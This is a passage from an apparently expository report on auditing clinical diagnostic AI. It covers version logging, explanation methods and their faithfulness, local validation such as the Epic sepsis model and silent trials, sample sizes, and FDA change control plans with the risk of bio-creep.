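Model files are usually cheap to store. A model with four billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 8 gigabytes, so the February version and its four successors take up 40 gigabytes. If the copies at thirty hospitals learn separately and produce 360 versions in a year, those versions take up nearly 3 terabytes. For images, the log can point to the file in the hospital's archive and store its hash instead of a second copy, as long as the archive does not compress or delete the original.

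Keeping an old version working may cost more than storing it. PACS-AI needs graphics processors with at least 48 gigabytes of memory, and a hospital's future hardware may not run a container built for today's machines.

The log is a sensitive medical record because it can include passages from the patient's notes and a minute-by-minute account of what the radiologist did, so a hospital can't keep everything forever. After a privacy assessment under Québec law, the PACS-AI developers adopted rules that require each site to log who opened what, when and why, and to set retention and destruction schedules.

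Those schedules determine which complaints an auditor can investigate. If the hospital deletes prompts after six months, an auditor cannot fully rerun a diagnosis that a patient questions after eight months, even if every model version survives. The law may require the hospital to keep logs for a minimum period, and a court may draw its own inference from missing records. Deleting a patient's images from the training data does not prevent a rerun, which uses the trained parameters rather than the training data, but it does prevent anyone from repeating the training exactly to find out how the parameters came about.

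A model on another company's servers is harder to reconstruct. The hospital can log the text it sent and received, but it never holds the parameters, so it cannot rerun the case once the supplier retires the model. The model's name may not identify the version. Wu, Nagori and colleagues tested ClinGuard with gpt-5.4-mini-2026-03-17, a hosted model whose name includes a date. The date identifies the version but doesn't keep it available. The hospital would need a contract requiring the supplier to preserve each version for as long as patients can complain. PACS-AI avoids the problem by running models on site, but this limits hospitals to models whose owners will provide the parameters.

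### How explanation methods work

A successful rerun would confirm that the February version gives this X-ray a score of 0.47, but it wouldn't explain why the score was so low. Researchers have developed several methods for explaining a single output. The auditor has to apply them to the February version, because a heat map made with October's software explains a different calculation.

A saliency map colours the image according to how strongly each region affected the score. The simplest kind shows how much the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. Grad-CAM, a common alternative, uses the larger patterns that a late layer of the network detects. It weights each pattern by its effect on the score and adds them together, which gives a blurrier map. For models that handle both images and text, developers often display attention, the weights that determine how much each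 part of the image contributes as the model produces the next word. All these maps show only location, so a bright patch over the edge of the lung does not reveal whether the classifier treated the line there as a collapsed lung or as a skin fold.

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) divides a prediction among the inputs. Suppose a model estimates a patient's risk from two facts, breathlessness and an earlier pneumothorax. With neither fact, it gives 10%. With breathlessness alone it gives 20%, with the earlier pneumothorax alone 25%, and with both 47%. Breathlessness adds 10 points if it enters first and 22 if it enters second, an average of 16. The earlier pneumothorax adds 15 or 27, an average of 21. Together they account for all 37 points between 10% and 47%. In general, the share of input *i* is

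φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)],

where n is the number of inputs, the sum covers every set S of inputs without *i*, and f(S) is the model's average output when only the inputs in S are known. Twenty inputs already give more than a million sets, so software usually samples them. It also has to fill in values for the missing inputs, often from other patients, and the choice can change the result.

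LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) helps explain a diagnosis by fitting a simple model around that one case. For an X-ray, it divides the image into patches called super-pixels, makes many copies with random patches hidden, and runs the diagnostic AI on each copy to get a score. It then fits a weighted sum to the scores, with one coefficient per patch, and gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. A patch with a large positive coefficient raised the score. *Unbox the black-box for the medical explainable AI* describes using LIME and a form of SHAP on super-pixels to interpret individual cases. Both methods only approximate the AI's behaviour, as *A Proposed Participatory Framework for Explainable AI in mHealth* notes, and a second run of LIME with different random copies may rank the patches differently.

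An auditor can ask a language model for its reasons, but the model generates its reply word by word from what came before, including its own earlier answer. It may therefore write that it found no line at the edge of the lung even if the image had no effect on that answer. The auditor can check by removing the cited evidence and running the case again. If the model still writes "no urgent finding" with the whole X-ray blanked out, the stated reason did not produce that answer.

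### Whether explanations match the computation

An explanation is faithful if it identifies the parts of the input that substantially influenced the output, and no others. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study in breast MRI, reviews earlier tests and notes that looking at a saliency map is not enough to judge whether it is faithful. Some saliency methods were insensitive to the model's parameters, so their maps could not be showing what the model had learned. In another test, researchers removed the pixels that a map ranked highest and retrained the model, and several methods did about as well as a random ranking. Changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice can also alter its map.

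The tests also have problems. Covering part of an X-ray with a grey square creates an image unlike any in the training data, so the output may change because of the square rather than what it hides.

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, tested models that answer questions about chest X-rays. They divided each image into a grid of 16 by 16 squares, greyed out one square at a time, and recorded how far the model's answer shifted. They then compared this map of influence with the model's attention map using rank correlation, where 1 means that both maps put the squares in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. For variants of MedGemma, a medical model that accepts images and text, the correlation was between −0.17 and −0.05. On a second set of X-rays it was about +0.06. The attention maps were therefore almost no help in identifying which regions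 had affected the answer.

Another model, LLaVA-RAD, had a positive correlation of 0.14, but it barely used the X-rays. In 99.1% of cases it gave the same answer from the text alone. If such a model explained its answer by describing the X-ray, there would be little reason to believe the explanation.

Sadanandan and Behzadan compared the language models with two conventional classifiers trained on chest X-rays. The classifiers' Grad-CAM maps overlapped with radiologists' outlines of disease significantly more than chance would predict. The contrast with the language models is smaller than that result suggests, because one classifier placed 21% of its map's total weight inside the outlines, about the same as the best MedGemma variant. The paper reports grid correlations only for the language models.

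*Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) distinguishes a heat map's overlap with a radiologist's outline from its faithfulness to the model. A map can cover the diseased area while the model relies on something else. A map that misses the disease can also be informative. *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?* describes a pneumonia classifier whose heat maps usefully drew attention to features outside the lungs, namely the word "PORTABLE" and the markers that show the patient's left side. Hospitals often use portable scanners for patients too ill to move, so the word can help to predict pneumonia without being a sign of it.

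### Whether explanations help clinicians catch errors

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that predates the current generation of models. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 clinicians reviewed written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes. Some cases came with AI predictions, from either a standard model or a systematically biased one. About half the clinicians also saw image-based explanations. Without any AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points.

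| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, explanations recovered 2.3 points of the loss, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2. The experiment did not show that explanations protect clinicians from a biased model, though it can't rule out a moderate benefit. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that some explanations clearly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians may not have recognised these highlights as a warning.

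Later studies leave much the same doubt about heat maps. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of imaging AI. Methods that attribute an output to parts of the image, as heat maps do, tended to improve clinicians' opinions of the system, but their effect on decisions was less clear. Several studies linked explanations that show similar cases or describe the image in terms of recognisable concepts to improvements in both opinions and decisions. The reviewers call the evidence methodologically fragile, and they rated every study with fewer than ten clinicians at high risk of bias. If a hospital's radiologists say they like the heat maps, that is not evidence that the maps help them catch mistakes.

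Explanations may even make wrong predictions harder to recognise, according to experimental evidence cited in *To explain or not to explain?* One way to investigate this is to give clinicians false explanations. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* reports doing so in ten cases, shuffling the reasons for a recommended dose without telling the doctors. If doctors become just as confident with shuffled reasons as with real ones, the explanation's content is not persuading them. Ten cases are too few to settle the matter, but an auditor could use the same design for diagnoses.

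### Whether each output needs an explanation

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current explanation methods can mislead doctors who use them to make decisions about individual patients. They recommend rigorous internal and external validation instead, and caution against requiring explainability for clinical use. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021) similarly argues that explanations added to a black box, a system whose workings its users can't follow, give users a false impression that they understand the system better. The paper calls this "ersatz understanding", a phrase quoted in Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*.

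Doctors have also long used treatments that nobody could explain. In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) cite the philosopher Alex John London's point that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" if those models are less accurate and nothing makes up for the loss.

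Hatherley and colleagues reply that patients benefit only if clinicians respond well to an output, and an accurate output does not guarantee a good response. A radiologist who can't tell why the software disagrees may ignore it when it is right. But they share much of the scepticism about explanations added afterwards, which are approximate and incomplete. Such explanations also cover only why a system reached a judgement, not whether the judgement is good. Hatherley and colleagues therefore defend systems that people can understand directly, even when they are somewhat less accurate. *The Allure of Simplicity* likewise concludes that interpretability by design is the most promising approach.

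The disagreement depends largely on how many errors clinicians would catch. Suppose a black box is wrong in 8% of cases and an interpretable system in 10%. If clinicians catch a quarter of the interpretable system's errors and none of the black box's, the final error rates are 7.5% and 8%, and the less accurate system is better for patients. If they catch only a tenth, the interpretable system's rate is 9%, and London is right. Jabbour and colleagues tested explanations of image models, not systems that were interpretable by design, so their results don't resolve the disagreement. An X-ray classifier is also hard to reduce to rules a radiologist could check.

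For the woman in the example, validation might show that the February version missed one pneumothorax in ten. She would then know how often such errors happened, but not what went wrong with her scan. An auditor who can rerun the case could use a heat map to choose what to test. If the map highlights a marker in the corner, the auditor can erase the marker and see whether the score rises. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* suggests a broader search, comparing the inputs that contribute most to correct predictions with those that contribute most to incorrect ones. Neither use requires trusting the explanation, because the auditor tests what it suggests. A clinician who has one patient and a few minutes usually can't run such tests, and should give a plausible heat map little weight as evidence that the output is right.

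### What updates do to a clinician's experience

Clinicians can learn when a system tends to fail even if they don't understand how it works. After a year of using a classifier, a radiologist may know that it often mistakes skin folds for pneumothorax and misses small pneumothoraces in patients lying down. This knowledge lets her catch some errors that a heat map would not reveal, but it applies only to the version she has used.

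A clinician who has learned when to distrust a system can make more mistakes after an update, even if the update improves the system. Suppose only 10 of every 100 flags on X-rays with a visible skin fold are correct, so a radiologist learns to dismiss them. The manufacturer then retrains the classifier, and 60 of every 100 are correct. If she keeps dismissing them, she rejects 60 true findings per 100 flags instead of 10.

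Four updates in eight months leave her about two months with each version, which may not be enough time to relearn it. If a new kind of error affects one X-ray in 500 and she reads 600 a month, she will see it two or three times before the next update. She will learn the true diagnosis for only some of those patients, so she may never notice the pattern. The heat maps can change too, since a retrained model may reach a similar score from different parts of the image.

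A radiologist would not learn which habits to drop from a notice that overall accuracy has improved. PACS-AI gives clinicians somewhat more information, because every model must have a versioned label listing its known failure modes and its performance by subgroup before clinicians can see its results. A hospital could go further by running the old and new versions on the same past X-rays and showing radiologists the cases where the result changed, along with the confirmed diagnosis. To do this, it must have kept a working copy of the old version.

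## Testing a system where it will be used

A hospital considering buying a diagnostic system usually starts with the manufacturer's accuracy figures, which come from other hospitals' patients and equipment. Local accuracy can be much worse. The best-known example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic patient records, released in 2018 and hundreds of American hospitals adopted.

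### The Epic Sepsis Model

The first version of Epic's sepsis model was a logistic regression that turned items in a patient's record into a risk score from 0 to 100. Epic had developed and validated it on 405,000 patient encounters. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on past records from the University of Michigan's hospital, covering 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays.

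The model's AUC was 0.63, well below what Epic had reported. At a threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of patients but missed two-thirds of those with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the findings. Epic said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, and had skipped the tuning a hospital does before launch. It also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

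The objection about the threshold is weak. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed even more patients with sepsis, and the AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. The benefit to the 183 patients is real, but they make up only about 7% of the sepsis cases. Staff would have had to respond to about 6,900 flagged stays (18% of 38,455), or roughly 38 for each of those 183 patients.

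The two sides also defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which he considers imprecise.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that other tests of the first version produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. The lowest came from researchers who counted only scores produced before treatment began. The model's inputs included antibiotic orders, so a high score could partly reflect a doctor's existing suspicion of sepsis.

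In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals train on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions in 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. The first version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and the second's from 0.82 to 0.92. But the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so Michigan would miss many more cases if it used Emory's threshold. According to Epic, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

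### Intended use and the harm of each error

A hospital can organise its own test around the five stages of the medical algorithmic audit: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) adapts the audit from a general method for auditing AI, and its main example is a system that detects hip fractures on X-rays.

During scoping, the auditor defines the system's intended use and impact. The hip system was meant to detect fractures near the top of the thigh bone, after which the patient would be admitted under an orthopaedic team. Its intended impact included faster surgery and fewer unnecessary scans. The auditor also names any outcome so severe that it should never happen.

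During mapping, the auditor first identifies the people and data the audit needs. The auditor then follows the patient's path through the hospital and lists possible failures at each step, with their causes and consequences. Engineers call this failure modes and effects analysis. The auditor gives each failure a risk priority number, which combines its severity, its frequency and the difficulty of detecting it in time. In the hip audit, severity ran from 1 (no injury) to 4 (possible injury or death), and frequency from 1 (at most once in six months) to 4 (several times a day). The auditor left detection out of the score because staff would have had trouble noticing most of the failures.

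For the pneumothorax classifier, a missed large pneumothorax might score 4 for severity and 2 for frequency, while a skin fold wrongly flagged as a pneumothorax might score 1 and 4. Multiplying gives 8 and 4, so the auditor would investigate the missed cases first. Liu and colleagues warn that the product only ranks risks and doesn't measure safety, and they advise against setting a cutoff for an acceptable value.

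In artifact collection, the auditor gathers the risk analysis, earlier evaluations, descriptions of the datasets and details of the model. Liu and colleagues give the complete training data low priority, because a model's errors on it often have little relation to its errors in use. Manufacturers rarely share a model's parameters, but the auditor can get most of the same benefit from a black-box audit, which involves submitting new cases and receiving the outputs.

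### Local cases and a reference standard

The test cases should come from the patients on whom staff will use the system, including those with poor images or several diseases. The hospital also has to choose a reference standard, which can change the result considerably. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system. The study applied three definitions of sepsis to the same 198,494 hospital visits.

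| Definition | Main purpose | Cases | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

A hospital should choose its definition before seeing these results, because otherwise it could pick the one that makes the system look best. The researchers also checked their computerised definitions by reviewing 35 patient records, which is enough to find a major coding error but not to measure how often the labels are wrong.

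### Running the system silently

The hospital can next run a frozen version of the system in a silent trial, with its outputs hidden from clinicians. *The silent trial* describes such a trial of a model that detects obstructive hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by blocked urine, in infants. The model's AUC fell from 0.90 in earlier testing to 0.50 in the silent trial, no better than chance. The developers found that the infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had changed. After they corrected for these changes, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further silent datasets.

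Hiding the output also keeps the system from influencing the reference standard. In Wong, Currey and colleagues' study of four health systems, staff could see the second version's alerts, which could prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics. These orders were part of the definition of sepsis. The researchers found no significant change in sepsis rates after the launch, which makes a large effect less likely. They would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care.

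A silent trial can't show whether clinicians will respond well to the output. It also raises an ethical problem, because the system may correctly flag a dangerous condition that staff have missed. Before the trial starts, the hospital should decide whether anyone will check the hidden results in time to help such a patient. If so, it should record each case in which that person intervenes.

*STEP* (2026), a paper on software for running silent trials in pathology, cites a review that found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries. The FDA's list of AI devices is far longer, although the two counts don't cover the same systems. Melissa McCradden, who leads a project to develop guidance for silent trials, says in the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* that she would like these trials to become mandatory.

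### Accuracy, calibration and subgroups

Dutta and colleagues ran a silent trial from March to August 2024. With the Sepsis-3 definition and a threshold of 9, the model caught 82% of sepsis cases and flagged 21% of all visits, and 11% of its flags were correct. The researchers judged the calibration relatively poor. Clinicians would need to know that the scores were not probabilities and that a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk, because a score from 0 to 100 looks like a percentage.

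The overall AUC of 0.89 was also misleading for ward staff. In 68% of visits, the patient went home from the emergency department, and sepsis was very rare in this group. Including many low-risk patients makes ranking easier. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was only 0.75. A hospital that plans to use the score on its wards should therefore test it on ward patients.

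The results also depend on whether hospital stays or individual scores are counted, because the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted both, using the threshold that caught 60% of cases. At Michigan, 13% of flagged stays involved sepsis, but only about one in 69 flagged scores was followed by sepsis within four hours. The first figure suits a daily watchlist, while the second is closer to what a nurse would experience if their phone rang at every high score.

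### Searching for failure modes

A failure mode is a condition in which a system repeatedly makes errors. Liu and colleagues recommend three ways to look for failure modes in the testing stage. The first is to review every false positive and false negative for common features. In the hip audit, this review showed that patients with abnormal bones or joints were overrepresented among the errors. The auditor then labelled all such hips in the dataset and found an error rate of 50% for them, compared with 2.5% overall.

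The auditor also tests subgroups chosen in advance, such as age groups, scanners or stages of treatment. Liu and colleagues describe a pneumothorax classifier whose AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for images that showed a chest drain and 0.77 for those that did not. Doctors insert this tube to treat the condition, so the classifier was partly detecting patients who had already been diagnosed. A hospital that tested many subgroups would find some differences by chance, so it should confirm a suspicious one with more cases.

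Adversarial testing means deliberately changing the input to see whether the system fails. In one such test, researchers showed that shoulder position and the markers for left and right could mislead a model that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays.

Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI*, automated part of this work. Their software, ModelAuditor, uses a language model to ask where a hospital will use an imaging system. Two copies of the model then debate which accuracy measures to use and which image changes to test. The software can choose from 22 kinds of change, such as dimmer lighting, blur or rotation. It applies the chosen changes to a sample of images, measures the loss of accuracy and writes a report. An audit takes five to ten minutes on a laptop and costs less than $0.50.

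The researchers first audited a prize-winning melanoma classifier, telling ModelAuditor that rural clinics would use the classifier with smartphone cameras. Modest changes in brightness reduced its sensitivity from 0.59 to 0.47. ModelAuditor's report described this as missing "every third melanoma", but a sensitivity of 0.47 means missing more than half. A hospital should check such a report against the numbers behind it. On a separate set of less carefully framed photographs, the classifier's AUC fell by more than 15%, as the researchers had expected from the audit.

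They then retrained four networks on images altered in the ways ModelAuditor recommended, and compared the results with those from AutoAugment, a standard recipe for altering training images. The table shows results for one network, ResNet-50, on images from places that supplied none of its training data. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity.

| Test | No alterations | AutoAugment | ModelAuditor |
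|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer in tissue slides, balanced accuracy | 87.1% | 91.8% | 95.3% |
| Chest X-rays, AUC | 0.748 | 0.775 | 0.777 |
| Skin lesions, AUC | 0.787 | 0.748 | 0.823 |

The advantage over AutoAugment is very small for chest X-rays, and on the tissue slides it almost disappeared with another network. A hospital usually can't retrain a commercial product, so it would benefit mainly from the list of weaknesses. That list will be incomplete because the 22 changes alter only the image. They could show that the hip system fails on blurred X-rays, but not that it fails on patients with abnormal bones. Kuhn and Buettner acknowledge that simulated changes can never be exhaustive.

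### Setting the threshold and deciding on use

The manufacturer's threshold may not suit local patients. The Lancet Digital Health's *Holding artificial intelligence to account* (2022) reports that the hip system's sensitivity fell at the threshold its developers had specified in advance. The hospital can choose its own by weighing missed cases against false alarms. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, lowering the pneumothorax threshold caught three more cases (48 instead of 45) and caused 95 more false alarms (190 instead of 95), or about 32 for each extra case. Net benefit expresses this trade-off as

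net benefit = (true positives − w × false positives) / number of patients,

where w is the harm of a false alarm as a fraction of the benefit of catching a case. If w is 1/20, the higher threshold is better (0.040 against 0.039). If w is 1/50, the lower one is (0.044 against 0.043). The value of w comes from clinical judgement about how much harm an unnecessary scan or a delayed diagnosis does. The hospital should also test the chosen threshold on patients whose results did not influence the choice, since it may fit the first group partly by luck.

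In the reflection stage, the auditor compares the results with the intended use and recommends what to do. The manufacturer may be able to retrain the model or change its instructions. Liu and colleagues say the hospital can use the system with more human checking, limit it to certain patients, or withdraw it. For the hip system, they suggest excluding patients with deformed thigh bones if further monitoring confirms the problem. This works only if staff can identify those patients before the software reads the X-ray, and the excluded patients may get worse care than everyone else.

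If the hospital goes ahead, it can set a minimum accuracy below which staff immediately take the system out of use. Applying this limit requires monitoring after launch. Each new version needs to be tested again.

### How many patients a test needs

Suppose a hospital expects a sensitivity of about 90% and wants to estimate it to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. The approximate number of patients with the disease is

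n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²,

where p is the expected sensitivity and d is the margin of error. With p = 0.9 and d = 0.05, this gives 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or about 138. If 1% of patients have the disease, the hospital has to test about 13,800 people to find 138 cases.

| Margin of error | Patients with the disease | Total at 1% prevalence | Total at 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 35 | 3,500 | 700 |
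| 5 points | 138 | 13,800 | 2,800 |
| 3 points | 384 | 38,400 | 7,700 |

Each subgroup needs 138 cases of its own for the same precision. If a subgroup makes up a tenth of all patients and has the same prevalence, the hospital would have to test 138,000 people to find 138 cases in it. Achieving good precision for every subgroup is therefore often impractical, and an audit should report the margin of error beside each result.

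Confirming the results with a reference standard, in this case a CT scan, adds to the work. With 90% sensitivity and specificity, the system would flag about 1,490 of the 13,800 patients and clear 12,310, including 14 with the disease. The hospital can't give everyone a CT scan, so it might scan all the flagged patients and a random 1,000 of the others. That sample would contain about one missed case on average. If it contained none, the estimated sensitivity would be 100%. With one it would be 91%, and with two 83%. The margin of error would be much wider than five points, even though the hospital had tested enough patients.

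### What a small hospital can do

The two smallest hospitals in Dutta and colleagues' trial together had 102 sepsis cases among 11,215 visits in five and a half months. If each hospital had half of those cases, it would need about 15 months to reach 138 cases, and the manufacturer might release a new version before then.

Small hospitals can pool their cases. The four health systems in Wong, Currey and colleagues' study each ran the same analysis and combined only the results, so no patient data left any site. But a pooled figure may not describe any one hospital well, as the thresholds of 14 and 37 suggest. Large hospitals also dominate the total, which can hide a failure at a small one. The two smallest at Mass General Brigham contributed under 2% of the sepsis cases. A pooled figure is also harder to interpret when each site has trained its own copy of the model, as the four health systems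 had, because it averages several versions.

An outside laboratory could run the system on a large collection of cases with confirmed diagnoses. The collection would include enough cases to test the system on a rare disease, and the hospital would avoid most of the statistical work. However, the laboratory's images come from other patients and scanners, and its test would not detect local faults, such as an archive that sends images in the wrong format. If the manufacturer pays for the test, the laboratory also has a reason to please the manufacturer.

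The hospital could instead take 138 confirmed cases from its own archive, plus a sample of patients without the disease. This greatly reduces the number of scans to check, but the confirmed cases will include only those that somebody diagnosed. If radiologists tend to miss small pneumothoraces, the sample will contain too few of them, and the system may appear more sensitive than it is. The hospital would also have to calculate the predictive value from the local prevalence, because the disease is much more common in the sample than among its patients.

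A short silent trial is still worthwhile, because detecting a collapse takes far fewer cases than measuring sensitivity precisely. Suppose the hospital collects 20 cases and rejects the system if it catches 13 or fewer. A system with a true sensitivity of 90% would fail about 0.2% of the time, while one whose sensitivity had fallen to 50% would fail about 94% of the time. At 1% prevalence, collecting 20 cases requires about 2,000 patients instead of 13,800. A small hospital could combine such a trial with pooled or laboratory results, although a fall from 90% to 80% would probably go unnoticed.

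## Deciding whether an update may go live

The FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged in use, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. A manufacturer generally has to file again after each significant change, which means many filings if it retrains its model every few months. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) along with a device, which lets the manufacturer make the agreed changes without filing each time.

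### What a change control plan contains

The FDA's non-binding guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), divides a plan into three parts: a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment. The August 2025 reissue keeps all three. The 2019 discussion paper had proposed only two, a list of planned changes and an "algorithm change protocol" for controlling them, which is now called the modification protocol.

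Suppose the pneumothorax classifier catches 90% of cases overall but only 80% in patients lying down, and its manufacturer wants to retrain it on more X-rays of such patients. In the description of modifications, the manufacturer lists this change and its performance targets, such as a sensitivity of at least 85% for patients lying down, with overall sensitivity and specificity no more than two percentage points below the original version's. It also states that staff will release the update manually, that every hospital will get the same version, and that there will be at most two updates a year. The FDA recommends listing only a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test, and every change must stay within the device's intended use.

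The modification protocol covers four subjects:

- For data management, the manufacturer explains where the new X-rays will come from, how it will establish the true diagnosis, and how it will keep the test images away from the developers. The FDA says test data should generally come from different sites than the training data.
- For retraining, it names the parts of the model that may change and what triggers the work, such as the arrival of 5,000 new images.
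- For performance evaluation, it fixes the measures, the statistical tests and the pass marks in advance. The new version has to face both the original and the most recent one.
- For update procedures, it describes how hospitals will install the new version, what users will learn about it, and how the company will monitor it afterwards.

In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination. Here the benefit is fewer missed cases in patients lying down. One risk is that the update makes the classifier less accurate for standing patients, so the protocol needs a separate test on them. If the plan also allows a new type of scanner, the manufacturer has to consider how the two changes affect each other.

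Suppose the retrained version catches 87% of cases in patients lying down, and overall sensitivity and specificity stay within two points of the original's. The manufacturer records the results, updates the instructions for use and releases the version without asking the FDA. If the version fails a pass mark because of the change itself, the manufacturer has to record the failure and keep the old version.

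An accurate update may still need a new submission if it departs from the plan. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a manufacturer has software that detects misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays, and its plan covers retraining to improve sensitivity. The manufacturer uses the same images to train the software to detect pneumothorax as well, and the new function is as accurate as the old one. It needs a new submission because the plan doesn't mention pneumothorax. In another example, the plan covers the change, but the manufacturer cannot follow its own protocol and substitutes a different reference standard, which also requires a new submission. A company that releases either update without one risks seizure of the product or a court injunction.

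Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the reissued guidance includes a flowchart for deciding whether a change needs a new submission. An auditor can use the same logic, letting an update go live only if the change was in the plan and the manufacturer followed the protocol.

### How many devices have a plan

Few manufacturers have used this option. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, examined AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that 43 of the 794 devices (5.4%) had a plan. A count based on new filings can miss updates made under these plans, but with so few plans it probably still misses only a small number.

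The researchers also checked whether the public could read each plan's list of modifications, protocol, impact assessment and explanation of how users would hear about changes. All four were available for 72% of the plans. Where companies explained how they would notify users, 70% relied on changes to the labelling or instructions, 30% on direct correspondence and 18% on release notes. A radiologist is unlikely to reread the instructions for software she uses every day, so she could miss a change that affects how she should interpret a flag.

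Dabek and colleagues say that barriers they could not identify must be holding manufacturers back. One likely barrier is that a plan covers only changes the manufacturer can foresee when filing it. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* describes this limit when discussing a European proposal for similar plans, and adds that developers of innovative systems often can't anticipate their changes.

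For example, the manufacturer of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (scarring of the lungs with no known cause), obtained a plan with the original authorisation and later used it to update the diagnostic model. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same statistical targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original. The developers kept each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets. Before release, they also had to show that the new version was not inferior to the previous one in subgroups of patients.

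These checks are sensible, but a new version can meet the original's targets and still perform worse than the original. If the target were a sensitivity of 70% and the original had reached 78%, a new version with 71% would pass the overall test. The subgroup comparison would probably catch a seven-point loss in a single update, but it might miss a series of smaller losses because each version would be compared only with the one before it.

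### How acceptable updates add up to harm

A manufacturer tests a new version for non-inferiority, which means showing that it is worse than the old one by no more than a chosen margin, because it can rarely prove that the two are equally good. Suppose the classifier starts with a sensitivity of 90% and the margin is one point. If the manufacturer compares each update with the version before it, ten updates in a row could each lose one point and still pass, leaving sensitivity at 80%. If it compares each update with the original instead, no version may fall below 89%.

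Statisticians call the gradual loss "bio-creep", a term from drug trials, where each new drug may be slightly worse than the one it had to match. The problem is worse for software because a company can produce a new version in weeks.

Useless updates can also pass by luck. Suppose a company tests twenty of them, each with a 5% chance of looking like an improvement. The chance that all twenty fail is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the chance that at least one passes is 64%, even though the company may believe that every test was strict. Lowering the chance for each update to 0.25% would reduce the chance that any of them passes to about 5%, but real improvements would then need much more evidence to pass.

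A narrower margin reduces bio-creep but requires testing on more patients. Suppose two equally sensitive versions disagree on 10% of patients with the disease. With a 5% error rate and an 80% chance of success, a manufacturer needs about 250 patients with the disease to show that the new version's sensitivity is no more than five percentage points lower, and about 6,200 to show that it is no more than one point lower. Manufacturers therefore have a practical reason to ask for wide margins, and a regulator who grants one should know how many times the manufacturer may use it.

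### The bio-creep simulations

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated different rules for approving updates. The 2019 FDA paper had left the design of such rules open. In the simulations, a manufacturer repeatedly proposed new versions of a classifier, and an automatic policy approved or rejected each one using newly collected data. An acceptable version had to be better in either sensitivity or specificity and no more than five points worse in the other.

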